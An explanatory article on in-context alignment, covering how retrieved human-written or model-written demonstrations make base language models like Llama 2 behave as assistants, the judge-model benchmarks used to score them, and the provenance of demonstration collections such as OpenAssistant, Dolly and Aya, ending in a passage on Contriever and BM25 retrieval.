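# Retrieving human-written demonstrations as in-context examples to align language models without fine-tuning

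## Base models, demonstrations and learning from the prompt

A large language model spends the first and longest phase of its training learning to continue text. After this phase alone, it often fails to answer requests. Developers usually fix this by training the model further on examples of good answers, but they can instead leave the model unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. A program searches a large collection of requests and answers for those most like the user's request and pastes them in front of it, and the model then continues the pattern. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, tried this on Llama 2, a family of openly available models from Meta. He called the approach in-context alignment, which means using examples in the prompt to get a model with no assistant training to behave as a helpful and safe assistant.

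In the best-known experiments, humans wrote only part of each example, though people often describe the examples as human-written. Han took the requests from Open Assistant, a collection that volunteers wrote, but had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write all the answers.

### What a base model does with a question

Language models handle text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). The training program compares this prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, appends it and repeats until it produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. A base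 model has been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions.

A base model asked for the capital of France may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). Han makes the same point about web pages, which often list related questions without answers. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report that base models given a bare question repeated it, added more questions, supplied background about the topic, or answered incoherently or unhelpfully. Each of these is a reasonable guess at how some document might continue. Base models also tend not to stop after answering. *phi-1.5*, a small Microsoft base model, could follow simple instructions but typically continued past the end of its answer (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*,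 2023).

A base model often already has the knowledge needed for an answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared the base model LLaMA-7B with a version further trained on about 3,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The training raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, only from 35.2 to 37.3, but it raised the score on a test of conversation from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. In-context alignment is an attempt to get the improvement in conversation without the training.

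How much there is to gain depends on the base model, and newer ones are less pure than the name suggests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, put 500 maths questions to several base models and had GPT-4o-mini sort the responses into answers and mere continuations. The Qwen2.5 models, from Alibaba, answered every time with no help from the prompt. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate of answering. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training text already contained questions joined to their answers. If so, examples in the prompt have less to add, and they may even get in the way: Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when given the bare question and 23.8% when four worked examples came first. That result concerns accuracy in maths rather than behaviour as an assistant, but it is a warning against carrying findings from 2023 models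 straight over to later ones. (The old behaviour has not vanished. Barolo ran the base version of a recent 3-billion-parameter Mistral model, and it still treated an instruction as text to complete.)

### Two uses for a demonstration

A demonstration is a request paired with an answer that shows the wanted behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on many such pairs. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists entirely of requests with good answers, so its weights change until an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. According to Barolo, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by human annotators, while current systems often use millions, written by both humans and machines.

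Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and training then changes the first model's weights to make highly ranked kinds of answers more likely.

In-context learning uses demonstrations and changes no weights. Let $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ be $k$ demonstrations, $x$ the new request and $\theta$ the weights of the base model. The answer $y$ is then a sample from

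$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x).$$

Everything to the right of the bar is the prompt. The model produces $y$ one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

When $k = 0$, the prompt contains only the question. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$ once, for all later requests. In-context learning keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the prompt instead. When a program retrieves the demonstrations, they differ from one request to the next.

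Putting two demonstrations before the question about France makes a base model more likely to answer it. Han's template labels each request "Question" and introduces each answer with "Here's an example answer". In a made-up prompt that uses this template, the first demonstration asks how many days a leap year has, and answers that it has 366, the extra one being 29 February. The second asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and answers that it was George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. The question about the capital of France comes next, and the prompt ends just after the words that introduce an answer. Because each earlier question has a one-sentence answer with a small extra fact, the likely continuation is a similar sentence giving "Paris" rather than a list of further questions, even though neither demonstration mentions France.

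After it answers, the model will probably write "Question" and invent a new question, because that continues the pattern. Han's program therefore stops generation when that label appears.

Lin and colleagues found that a template with labels but no examples was enough to get base models to answer consistently. The answers were poor, though. GPT-4 rated Llama-2-7B's answers 3.05 out of 5 for helpfulness on average.

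All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process in the prompt and answer combined. Llama 2 has a window of 4,096 tokens. Han kept 1,000 for the answer and allowed about 3,000 for demonstrations, enough for 9.4 demonstrations on average. Llama 1's window is half that size and fit an average of 3.2. Barolo gives GPT-5's window as 400,000 tokens, so the limit is much looser for recent models than it was in these experiments.

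### Retrieving examples is not retrieving facts

For language models, "retrieval" usually means retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can use the facts in them. Retrieving demonstrations uses similar search tools to find examples of good answers. Suppose a user asks whether Facebook, the company, ever changed its name. A document search would aim to return a news report about the change. A demonstration search might return a question about another firm's history and a good answer to it, and neither would need to mention Meta.

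The model then has to get the fact from its weights. Lin and colleagues put this question to the base model Mistral-7B after three fixed examples, whose answers they had curated for style. The examples were about a stolen-money dispute, a police interrogation and renewable energy. The model correctly gave the new name. The examples could not have supplied the name, so if the model had not learned it in pre-training, it would probably have given a well-formatted but wrong answer.

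The distinction between demonstrations and documents is not perfectly sharp. A demonstration on a closely related subject can happen to contain a fact the new answer needs, and documents can contain norms as well as facts. For example, *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called OPO that uses retrieval-augmented generation to adapt to human values that vary with time and place.

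In their survey, Pan and colleagues sort tuning-free methods by whether they act before, during or after generation. Methods that act before generation change or screen the input, and include in-context alignment and rewriting the user's request. Methods that act during generation alter token probabilities or the model's internal activations, which often requires access that commercial providers do not give. After generation, a program can filter or revise the finished answer. Much of the interest in all these methods comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model gains its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that alignment teaches it which format and style to use. Pan and colleagues' main reservation about methods that act on the input is that a handful of examples or a hand-made prompt may not generalise to new situations.

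### How researchers score the answers

Most of the experiments on in-context alignment rely on a judge model, a strong language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. They use one because a request for a poem or for advice has no single correct answer to check against, and paying people to read thousands of responses is slow and expensive.

The simplest result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge model picks one system's answer over another's. Han sampled five answers to each of 300 requests from the test set of LIMA, a 2023 study of fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 compare them with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters won 11.4% of the time when given only the request and 78.4% with retrieved demonstrations. The win rate depends heavily on the opposing system. Against the ChatGPT of June 2023, the same model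 with retrieved demonstrations won only 16.3% and drew 21.7%, which Han reports as a win-or-draw rate of 38.0%.

**MT-Bench**, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. The second turn builds on the first, for instance by asking for the previous answer again with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 usually scores each turn from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's answer, and the final score is the average over all 160 turns. The second turn makes the test harder for a prompted base model, which has to keep track of a conversation as well as recognise a question.

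**AlpacaEval 2.0** goes back to win rates. It has 805 requests, and the rival is GPT-4 Turbo, which also acts as the judge model and gives a probability that the other system's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. The trouble was length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked one version of GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and then to be detailed, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression to the judge model's verdicts:

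$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(a + b \tanh(\Delta/\sigma) + c\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $a$ is the general difference between the two systems, $\Delta$ the difference in length between their answers, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of request $x$. The coefficients $b$ and $c$ measure how strongly length and difficulty affect the verdict. Setting $\Delta$ to zero removes the middle term and gives an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With the correction, the same change of instruction moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation with the model ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected score can still be manipulated somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested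 length moved one model's corrected score between 23% and 29%, so a lead of a few points on this benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better.

Lin and colleagues built **just-eval-instruct** because a single overall score doesn't show which aspects of the answers have improved. Of its 1,000 requests, 800 are ordinary, and GPT-4 scores the answers to these from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 are meant to elicit harmful content, and ChatGPT scores those answers on safety. The headline figure is the unweighted mean of the six scores, which can mislead. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B eight fixed examples instead of three, the mean rose from 4.33 to 4.37, even though only safety improved and the other five scores fell.

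Judge models agree with people fairly well on overall preference but seem less reliable on correctness. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. Lin and colleagues found 87.8% agreement between people and GPT-based verdicts on their own benchmark. However, when Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, it judged a wrong answer to be right in 14 of the 20 trials. Giving it a reference solution that it had worked out beforehand reduced this to three.

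The same study named three biases that later work often revisits: judge models may favor answers in a certain position (usually the first), long answers, and their own writing. When Zheng and colleagues padded lists with rephrased copies of items already in them, two of three judge models preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. The study had too little evidence to conclude whether judge models prefer their own writing.

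*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) retested five newer judge models and found that position now had almost no effect. Three of the five still favoured long answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured short ones. The largest bias was towards markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type). When two answers had the same content, four of the models chose the formatted one 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Judge models that also handle images may be more biased, since *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds effects of position, length and self-preference in them.

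These biases matter for in-context alignment because a model readily copies length and layout from the examples in its prompt. Some of a measured gain could therefore come from matching the style that the judge model favors. It is hard to say how much, because Han relied mainly on GPT-4, as did Lin and colleagues, and Soumik did not test that model. Its successor, GPT-4o, was nearly neutral about formatting. Length alone does not produce a high score on just-eval-instruct. Llama-2-7B with an empty template wrote 162 words per answer and averaged 2.90, while the fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 155 and averaged 4.44.

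## What counts as a human-written demonstration, and where the collections come from

The label "human-written" may be true of only half of each demonstration, as in Han's pool. A more exact label would specify who wrote the request, who wrote the answer, and who, if anyone, checked the answer or ranked it against others.

The requests, the answers and the checking matter for different reasons. The requests in a candidate pool determine which new requests will have a close match there. A base model copies the answers, so the writer's habits of length, tone and caution can reappear in its output. Checking reduces the number of wrong, rude or irrelevant examples, but it doesn't change whether a person wrote them. In the strict sense, a demonstration is human-written only if people wrote both the request and the answer, and a collection that meets this definition can still be full of mistakes.

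### Paid contractors

Many later collections borrow from InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for it through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Candidates first took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the replies.

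Those who passed got training, detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. They had to work out what the user wanted, skip requests that were too unclear, and put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Anyone who reuses a collection as examples also adopts priorities like these, usually without seeing them.

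At first, customers rarely sent GPT-3 instruction-like requests, so the contractors also wrote the requests. They invented some freely, based others on uses that customers had named when applying for access, and wrote others as an instruction with several worked examples. OpenAI later added requests from people trying out early InstructGPT models, after filtering out personal information.

The usual figure of 13,000 demonstrations overstates how much the contractors wrote. Of the 12,725 requests in the training set, contractors wrote 11,295 and users 1,430, and many of the contractors' requests were variations on one another. For example, a contractor might write the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and label five tweets as positive or negative. OpenAI could turn this into five records, each with a different tweet as the request and the other four tweets and their labels placed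 before it as examples. This probably explains why the contractors' requests averaged 437 tokens while the median answer to them had only 18. The median answer to users' requests had 39. Much of the collection therefore seems to consist of labels and short phrases, not the full paragraphs that people now expect from a chatbot.

The contractors also ranked answers, but models generated those answers, so the rankings do not identify the best demonstrations. Over 96% of the data is in English. OpenAI never released the data, so outside researchers can copy its design but cannot retrieve examples from it.

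### Old datasets in new wording

Language researchers were paying people to write questions and correct answers long before chatbots became popular. For *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) publicly invited people to recast such material as instructions. The 88 contributors included language researchers and students doing a class project. The collection covers 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with about 5 million examples.

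Every task has a definition, 57 words long on average, that should be enough for an ordinary speaker to do the task. Each task also has a few examples of right and wrong outputs with short explanations, and up to 6,500 cases, each an input with one or more acceptable outputs. A program can make a demonstration by joining the definition to one input and using an acceptable output as the answer.

The requests in this collection came from several sources. A contributor either wrote the task definition or took it from the instructions given to the original dataset's annotators. The input and output usually came from that dataset. For synthetic tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string, a short program could generate both.

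Quality control was thorough but concentrated on the instructions, so the answers are mostly as good or bad as they were in the original datasets. An automatic test looked for missing fields, duplicate cases and badly unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed the wording, typically over four to six rounds. Crowdworkers also reported typos and unclear passages, but in the English tasks only, because Wang and colleagues found it hard to recruit good crowdworkers in other languages.

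The bigger weakness for anyone who wants an assistant is that few of the requests people send assistants are like these. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two other collections of recast datasets, and compared each model with GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations. On customers' requests, human judges preferred the FLAN version 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%.

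Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on tasks from their own collection. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on part of the collection and tested it on 119 English tasks it had not seen. It beat InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters, by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. In both experiments, models did better on requests that resembled the collection they were trained on. The models were fine-tuned, but this pattern should apply at least as strongly to retrieval, since a retriever can return only demonstrations that are in its pool.

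### Volunteers

OpenAssistant, the source of Han's requests, was an attempt to build an open equivalent of the data behind ChatGPT. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that over 13,500 volunteers contributed through a website. The first release has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. English and Spanish account for 71% of the messages, while Slovak has only 19. Spanish has such a large share because prominent people in Spanish-language machine learning publicised the project.

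Volunteers could write an opening request, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label messages or rank replies. The organisers wanted requests that reflected real needs and varied in phrasing and politeness. Answers had to be polite, concise and based on credible sources. When answering questions about medicine, law or chemistry, the writer had to warn of the dangers and remind the user that a language model can be wrong. If a user asked for an opinion, the writer had to present at least two common viewpoints without attributing any to the assistant, which by default had no opinions.

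People wrote these answers in the role of an assistant, so the answers are not a sample of how people naturally reply to each other. They are convenient as examples, though, because a base model that imitates them will sound like an assistant rather than a stranger on a forum.

In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26, so the demonstrations don't come from a cross-section of the public either. The survey went out on the project's chat server, so it probably over-represents the most active contributors, but a small number of them wrote a large part of the collection. The organisers awarded points and published leaderboards to encourage good work. Moderators had a separate "Trollboard", which listed the contributors with the most complaints and down-votes. The collection's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

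### From a conversation tree to request-answer pairs

OpenAssistant's messages form trees. Each tree starts with one request, which can have several replies, and each reply can have replies of its own. The OpenAssistant dataset page shows part of a tree that starts with the question "Why can't we divide by 0?"

After a volunteer submits a question like this, other volunteers label it for spam, rule-breaking and quality. Kilcher and colleagues report that each opening request received three reviews at the time of their paper, though settings changed during the project. A lottery then picks which accepted requests continue, because far more people wanted to write openings than answers. Of the 66,497 trees in the full release, 52,159 are single requests still in this lottery.

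The division question passed the screening, and the printed part of its tree has two replies. One begins by explaining why we cannot divide by zero, and the other starts from the result of such a division. Under the second reply, a user complains that maths is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, and an assistant then explains what they are.

Volunteers rank competing replies by looking at them side by side. Accuracy and helpfulness come first, and length should not count. A reply that admits ignorance belongs below a correct one and above an incorrect one. At least three people rank each set, and a voting method called ranked pairs combines their lists:

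1. For every pair of replies, count how many people preferred each one.
2. Sort these pairwise wins from the strongest to the weakest.
3. Accept them in that order, but skip any that would create a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

If two people rank three replies in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, then A and B each beat C by three votes to none and A beats B by two to one, so the final order is A, B, C. With only two replies, as in the printed part of the division tree, the method is a majority vote.

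The raw data needs filtering before it can serve as a candidate pool. The first step is to discard unfinished trees, spam and deleted messages. OpenAssistant offers a file with these already removed, which contains 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages. Each tree has one opening request, so the full collection of 161,443 messages provides only about 10,000 opening requests with answers across all its languages. The builder of the pool can then filter by language, using helper code in OpenAssistant's *oasst data*.

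The simplest way to choose answers is to keep each opening request with only its top-ranked reply, which turns the division tree into one pair. Keeping both replies gives two pairs with the same request, and a retriever that finds one will probably also find the other, which uses up space in the prompt.

Later turns are harder to use as examples because they can depend on what came before. The explanation of irrational numbers, for instance, answers a message that makes full sense only after the earlier conversation. A builder can treat the whole conversation up to that point as the request, which makes for a long example, or leave the explanation out. Taking the best-ranked reply at every step can also remove later exchanges. The exchange about irrational numbers follows the second reply about division, so it is lost if volunteers preferred the first. For one of their fine-tuning runs, Kilcher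 and colleagues limited the data to 20 languages, apparently kept the two best replies to each message, and got 29,899 training examples.

OpenAssistant's collection includes 8,576 machine-written messages, each marked as synthetic. An early OpenAssistant model wrote the sample message on the dataset page, a story set in the winter of 2035, and three reviewers accepted it. Anyone who wants only human demonstrations also has to use the marker to remove these messages, because a good review does not mean that a person wrote the text.

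### Company staff, small sets and many languages

Databricks, a data software company, had its own staff write demonstrations, partly for legal reasons. It wanted a model that businesses could use freely, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that several open models of the time, including Alpaca and Vicuna, were barred from commercial use because of their training data. The company held a contest for its 5,000 employees to write original material. Chief executive Ali Ghodsi described the exercise as "reverse Jeopardy" in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023).

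Dolly has about 15,000 demonstrations in American English. According to Databricks, its employees wrote requests and answers in seven categories borrowed from InstructGPT, plus a free-form one. They could not use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia, which was allowed only for some categories. From halfway through, they could also answer a colleague's question if they rephrased it and could reasonably expect to answer correctly. Databricks released everything under CC BY-SA 3.0, which permits commercial use if users credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms.

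Dolly does well on the first two questions and less well on the third. Databricks kept the instructions short so that more people would finish the task, and warns that this may have reduced consistency. Unlike OpenAssistant, Dolly has no rival answers to rank. Some records also include a passage copied from Wikipedia, sometimes with the citation numbers still in it. A base model given examples with those numbers may well start to produce them, so they are worth removing before using Dolly as a pool.

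Other researchers have used a small number of carefully chosen examples. LIMA, the fine-tuning study from which Han took his test requests, used 1,000. About 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers prepared the other 250 by hand. People wrote both the prompts and the responses in the website material, but they were writing for other people, not to train an assistant. No Robots, from the AI company Hugging Face, has 10,000 English demonstrations written by hired annotators, in a mix of categories modelled on InstructGPT's. Its licence does not allow commercial use.

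Aya covers many more languages. Nearly 3,000 volunteers, coordinated by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, produced about 204,000 pairs in 65 languages. Fluent speakers wrote new pairs in their own languages and corrected existing ones. A corrected pair is hard to classify by who wrote the answer, since the speaker may have changed every sentence or only a word or two.

### Cases that strain the definition

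Pairing human requests with model answers has become common. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. They removed toxic conversations, took the first user message from each of the rest and deleted duplicates, which left 453,889 requests. They replaced the original answers with new ones written by two openly available models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, and discarded any new answer longer than 2,000 tokens because it was probably repetitive.

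These pairs don't meet the strict definition of human-written demonstrations, because only the requests are human-written, as the phrase "human-written instructions" in the title indicates. Human-written requests still seem to help. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 49,052 of their pairs, it scored 6.20 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.61 after training on 49,052 pairs in which Llama 3.1 405B had written both the requests and the answers. When Gemma wrote the answers and each set had 200,000 pairs, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. Some of the gap in the first comparison may come from selection, because Ma and colleagues used the highest-scoring ninth of their own pairs. These results also come from fine-tuning, so they don't show whether human or model answers work better as examples in a prompt.

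In the same study, Ma and colleagues built a Japanese version of the data by translating the English requests with DeepL and having the models answer in Japanese. People thought of the requests but wrote none of the Japanese, which further complicates the question of what counts as human-written. Models trained on this data followed Japanese instructions well but remained weak on questions about Japanese culture, which is unsurprising, since the requests came mostly from people writing in English.

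Ma and colleagues sort the public collections by who wrote each half. A selection shows how rare it is for people to have written both:

| Collection | Requests by | Answers by | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | people | people | 15,011 |
| OpenAssistant 2 (a later release) | people | people | 128,575 |
| WildChat | people | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 529,428 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | people | 25 models | 1,000,000 |
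| Ma and colleagues, English, Llama answers | people | Llama 3.1 405B | 453,055 |
| Magpie-Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 1,468,352 |

Collections such as UltraChat and Magpie are model-written, however natural they sound. Models wrote both sides of UltraChat's conversations. (Ma and colleagues name GPT-3.5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, but the collection is model-written either way.) Magpie was built more cheaply, by giving a fine-tuned model only the formatting that comes before a user's message. The model filled in a plausible request, which it could then answer.

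The hardest case is the crowdworker who secretly uses a language model, because the records will show a human author. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI on the survey itself.)

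The 44% is the share of surveyed researchers who noticed at least some model use, not the share of crowdsourced text that models produced. Some of the other researchers may have missed it or never looked. Velutharambath and colleagues cite earlier studies that come closer to measuring how common model use is among crowdworkers. One estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used models to produce text. In another, 34% of participants on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific said they had used one for open-ended questions. Neither figure is specific to people writing demonstrations. Writing a demonstration takes more effort than answering a survey question, so these writers may be more tempted to use a model, but organisers may also screen and supervise them more closely.

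Researchers have no dependable way to tell whether a worker used a model. The 44 who noticed model use mostly relied on an artificial-sounding style or suspiciously fast completion (28 mentioned each). Only nine had a worker volunteer the information. Style is a particularly poor clue for demonstrations, because most organisers ask for fluent, evenly structured answers. Warnings and blocks on copy and paste may deter some people, but anyone can retype an answer from another screen. Of the researchers who found model-written text, 57% excluded at least some of it, while 14% reported keeping such text with no special treatment.

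OpenAssistant also had volunteers who posted ChatGPT's answers in early 2023. Its organisers banned them, deleted their contributions and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues accept that some model text will have got through. The guidelines told volunteers not to paste text from other sources, including ChatGPT, "without editing", which a volunteer could take as permission to paste and then edit. The phrase search could also have flagged honest contributors, since the guidelines told them to mention that the assistant was a language model.

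In practice, then, human authorship has to be a matter of degree. InstructGPT and Super-NaturalInstructions predate ChatGPT, so hidden model use is much less of a concern there. For later collections, researchers can usually establish only that the organisers asked for human writing and took some steps to get it.

### What is available now

Developers of current assistants seldom share their demonstrations. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixing It in Post* that most of the data used to turn leading base models into assistants remains private, and that companies disclose little about how they made it. Outsiders therefore cannot answer any of the three questions about this data.

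The large open collections mix human-written and model-written text. Tulu 3's has 0.94 million pairs. It combines requests by real users, from sources such as WildChat and OpenAssistant, with specialised material and requests that GPT-4o, prompted with various personas, wrote to fill gaps in maths, coding, safety and instruction-following. Many of the real users' requests also come with a model's answer, because WildChat's answers are from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. SmolTalk, with about 1.1 million examples, relies more heavily on models. It starts from a Magpie collection and adds three sets generated with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, along with maths, code and long documents.

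Tulu and SmolTalk also differ in the kinds of examples they could offer a retriever. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label every example, and found that 36% of Tulu's examples concern maths, while editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together make up only about 10%. In SmolTalk, those four categories make up about 30%. About 95% of Tulu's examples are single exchanges, whereas 70% of SmolTalk's are longer conversations, which would need to be cut or given context, as OpenAssistant's trees do. Large pools of varied requests are easy to find, but anyone who also wants human-written answers still depends largely on Dolly, OpenAssistant, Aya and a few smaller sets, most of which date from 2023 or early 2024.

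## Retrieving examples for a new request, step by step

A candidate pool can hold thousands of demonstrations, but a prompt may have room for only about ten. Using a search program to choose them predates in-context alignment. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried it on OpenAI's GPT-3 in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, after noticing how much the choice of examples mattered. Over five random draws of examples, GPT-3's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. On 100 factual questions, it got 46% right when the prompt contained the ten most similar questions in the pool with their answers, and 31% when it contained the ten least similar.

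Those tasks have short answers that a program can check. Han's August 2023 note applied the same kind of search to open-ended chat, and appears to be the first to do so. Han thought hardly anyone had explored using examples to make base models chat, and a few months later Lin and colleagues also knew of few attempts. In one of them, another team used a fixed set of 14 examples in 2022 as a step in training an assistant.

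### From request to prompt

Han writes the method in one line:

$$r \sim \pi_\theta(R(p; D),\, p).$$

Here $p$ is the new request, $D$ is the candidate pool, $R$ is the retriever, and $R(p; D)$ is the handful of demonstrations it returns for $p$. As in the earlier formula for in-context learning, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability distribution over possible continuations given by the base model with weights $\theta$, and the response $r$ is a random draw from it. The only difference is that the examples now depend on $p$.

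In practice this takes seven steps:

1. An encoder, which is a fairly small neural network, turns the request in each demonstration into a vector (a list of numbers). This happens once, before any user arrives.
2. When a new request comes in, the same encoder turns it into a vector too.
3. The retriever scores each demonstration by how similar its vector is to the new one, and sorts them from most to least similar.
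4. The program works down the list and collects demonstrations. It skips any that is longer than 500 tokens and stops at the first that would take the total past 3,000.
5. It reverses the order, so that the most similar demonstration comes last.
6. It puts the demonstrations and the new request into the question-and-answer template, ending with the words that introduce an answer.
7. The base model writes up to 1,000 tokens.

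The encoder processes only the requests, so a bad answer to a closely matching request gets into the prompt as easily as a good one.

The last step uses a setting called temperature, which Han set to 0.7. The program divides the model's raw score for each possible token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Values below 1 therefore favour the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature of zero means always taking the top one. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports that such settings play a crucial role in in-context alignment. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which is one reason not to compare their scores too closely with Han's.

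### A worked example

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?" The pool has six demonstrations, and the retrieved examples can total up to 1,000 tokens, the limit Han used when he tried the method on Llama 1. The similarity scores and demonstration lengths in this example are invented.

| Request in the pool | Similarity | Tokens | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
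| How do I remove coffee from a white tablecloth? | 0.82 | 290 | Added (total 290) |
| Write a complete guide to washing clothes. | 0.77 | 640 | Skipped, over 500 |
| What gets grass stains out of jeans? | 0.74 | 310 | Added (total 600) |
| Which red wine goes with lamb? | 0.61 | 240 | Added (total 840) |
| How do I iron a linen shirt? | 0.55 | 330 | Would make 1,170, so the search stops |
| Who invented the washing machine? | 0.41 | 110 | Never considered |

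The finished prompt lists the questions about lamb, grass stains and coffee in that order, each followed by its answer, and ends with the new request.

The washing guide exceeds the 500-token limit, so the program skips it and continues. The ironing question is short enough to be an example but doesn't fit in the remaining space, so the search ends. The question about the washing machine would have fitted, bringing the total to 950, but the program never reaches it. That matters little here. The 500-token limit is a bigger concern because it removes long answers however relevant they are, so a request for a long essay may retrieve only short examples.

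### Matching by meaning and by words

Han's retriever was Contriever, which Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) describe in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*. It is a dense retriever, meaning that it represents each text by a vector in which most of the numbers are not zero. Its encoder $f$ processes a text and averages the network's final outputs over all the tokens. The score for a request $p$ and a candidate $d$ is the dot product of their vectors:

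$$s(p, d) = \langle f(p), f(d) \rangle = \sum_i f(p)_i\, f(d)_i.$$

The program multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results to get their dot product. Many other systems use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors so that only their directions count. In both cases, the encoder processes each text separately, which makes a large pool practical. A network that processed the new request and a candidate together could compare them more finely, but it would have to process the whole pool again for every new request.

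Izacard and colleagues trained Contriever without labeled pairs of similar texts. They took two random passages from the same document and trained the encoder to score such pairs high and pairs from different documents low. Passages from one document tend to share a subject even when their wording differs, so the encoder learns to place texts on related subjects near each other. The two passages can also overlap, which encourages the encoder to use exact word matches.

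The main alternative is BM25, a formula for matching words that search engines have used for decades. In its standard form it gives a candidate $d$ the score

$$\sum_{w \in p} \text{IDF}(w)\, \frac{n(w,d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{n(w,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{L}\right)}.$$

The sum runs over the words $w$ in the new request. $\text{IDF}(w)$ is large for words that are rare in the pool, $n(w,d)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the candidate $d$, $|d|$ is the candidate's length, and $\bar{L}$ is the average candidate length. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repeated uses of a word stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls the penalty for long texts.

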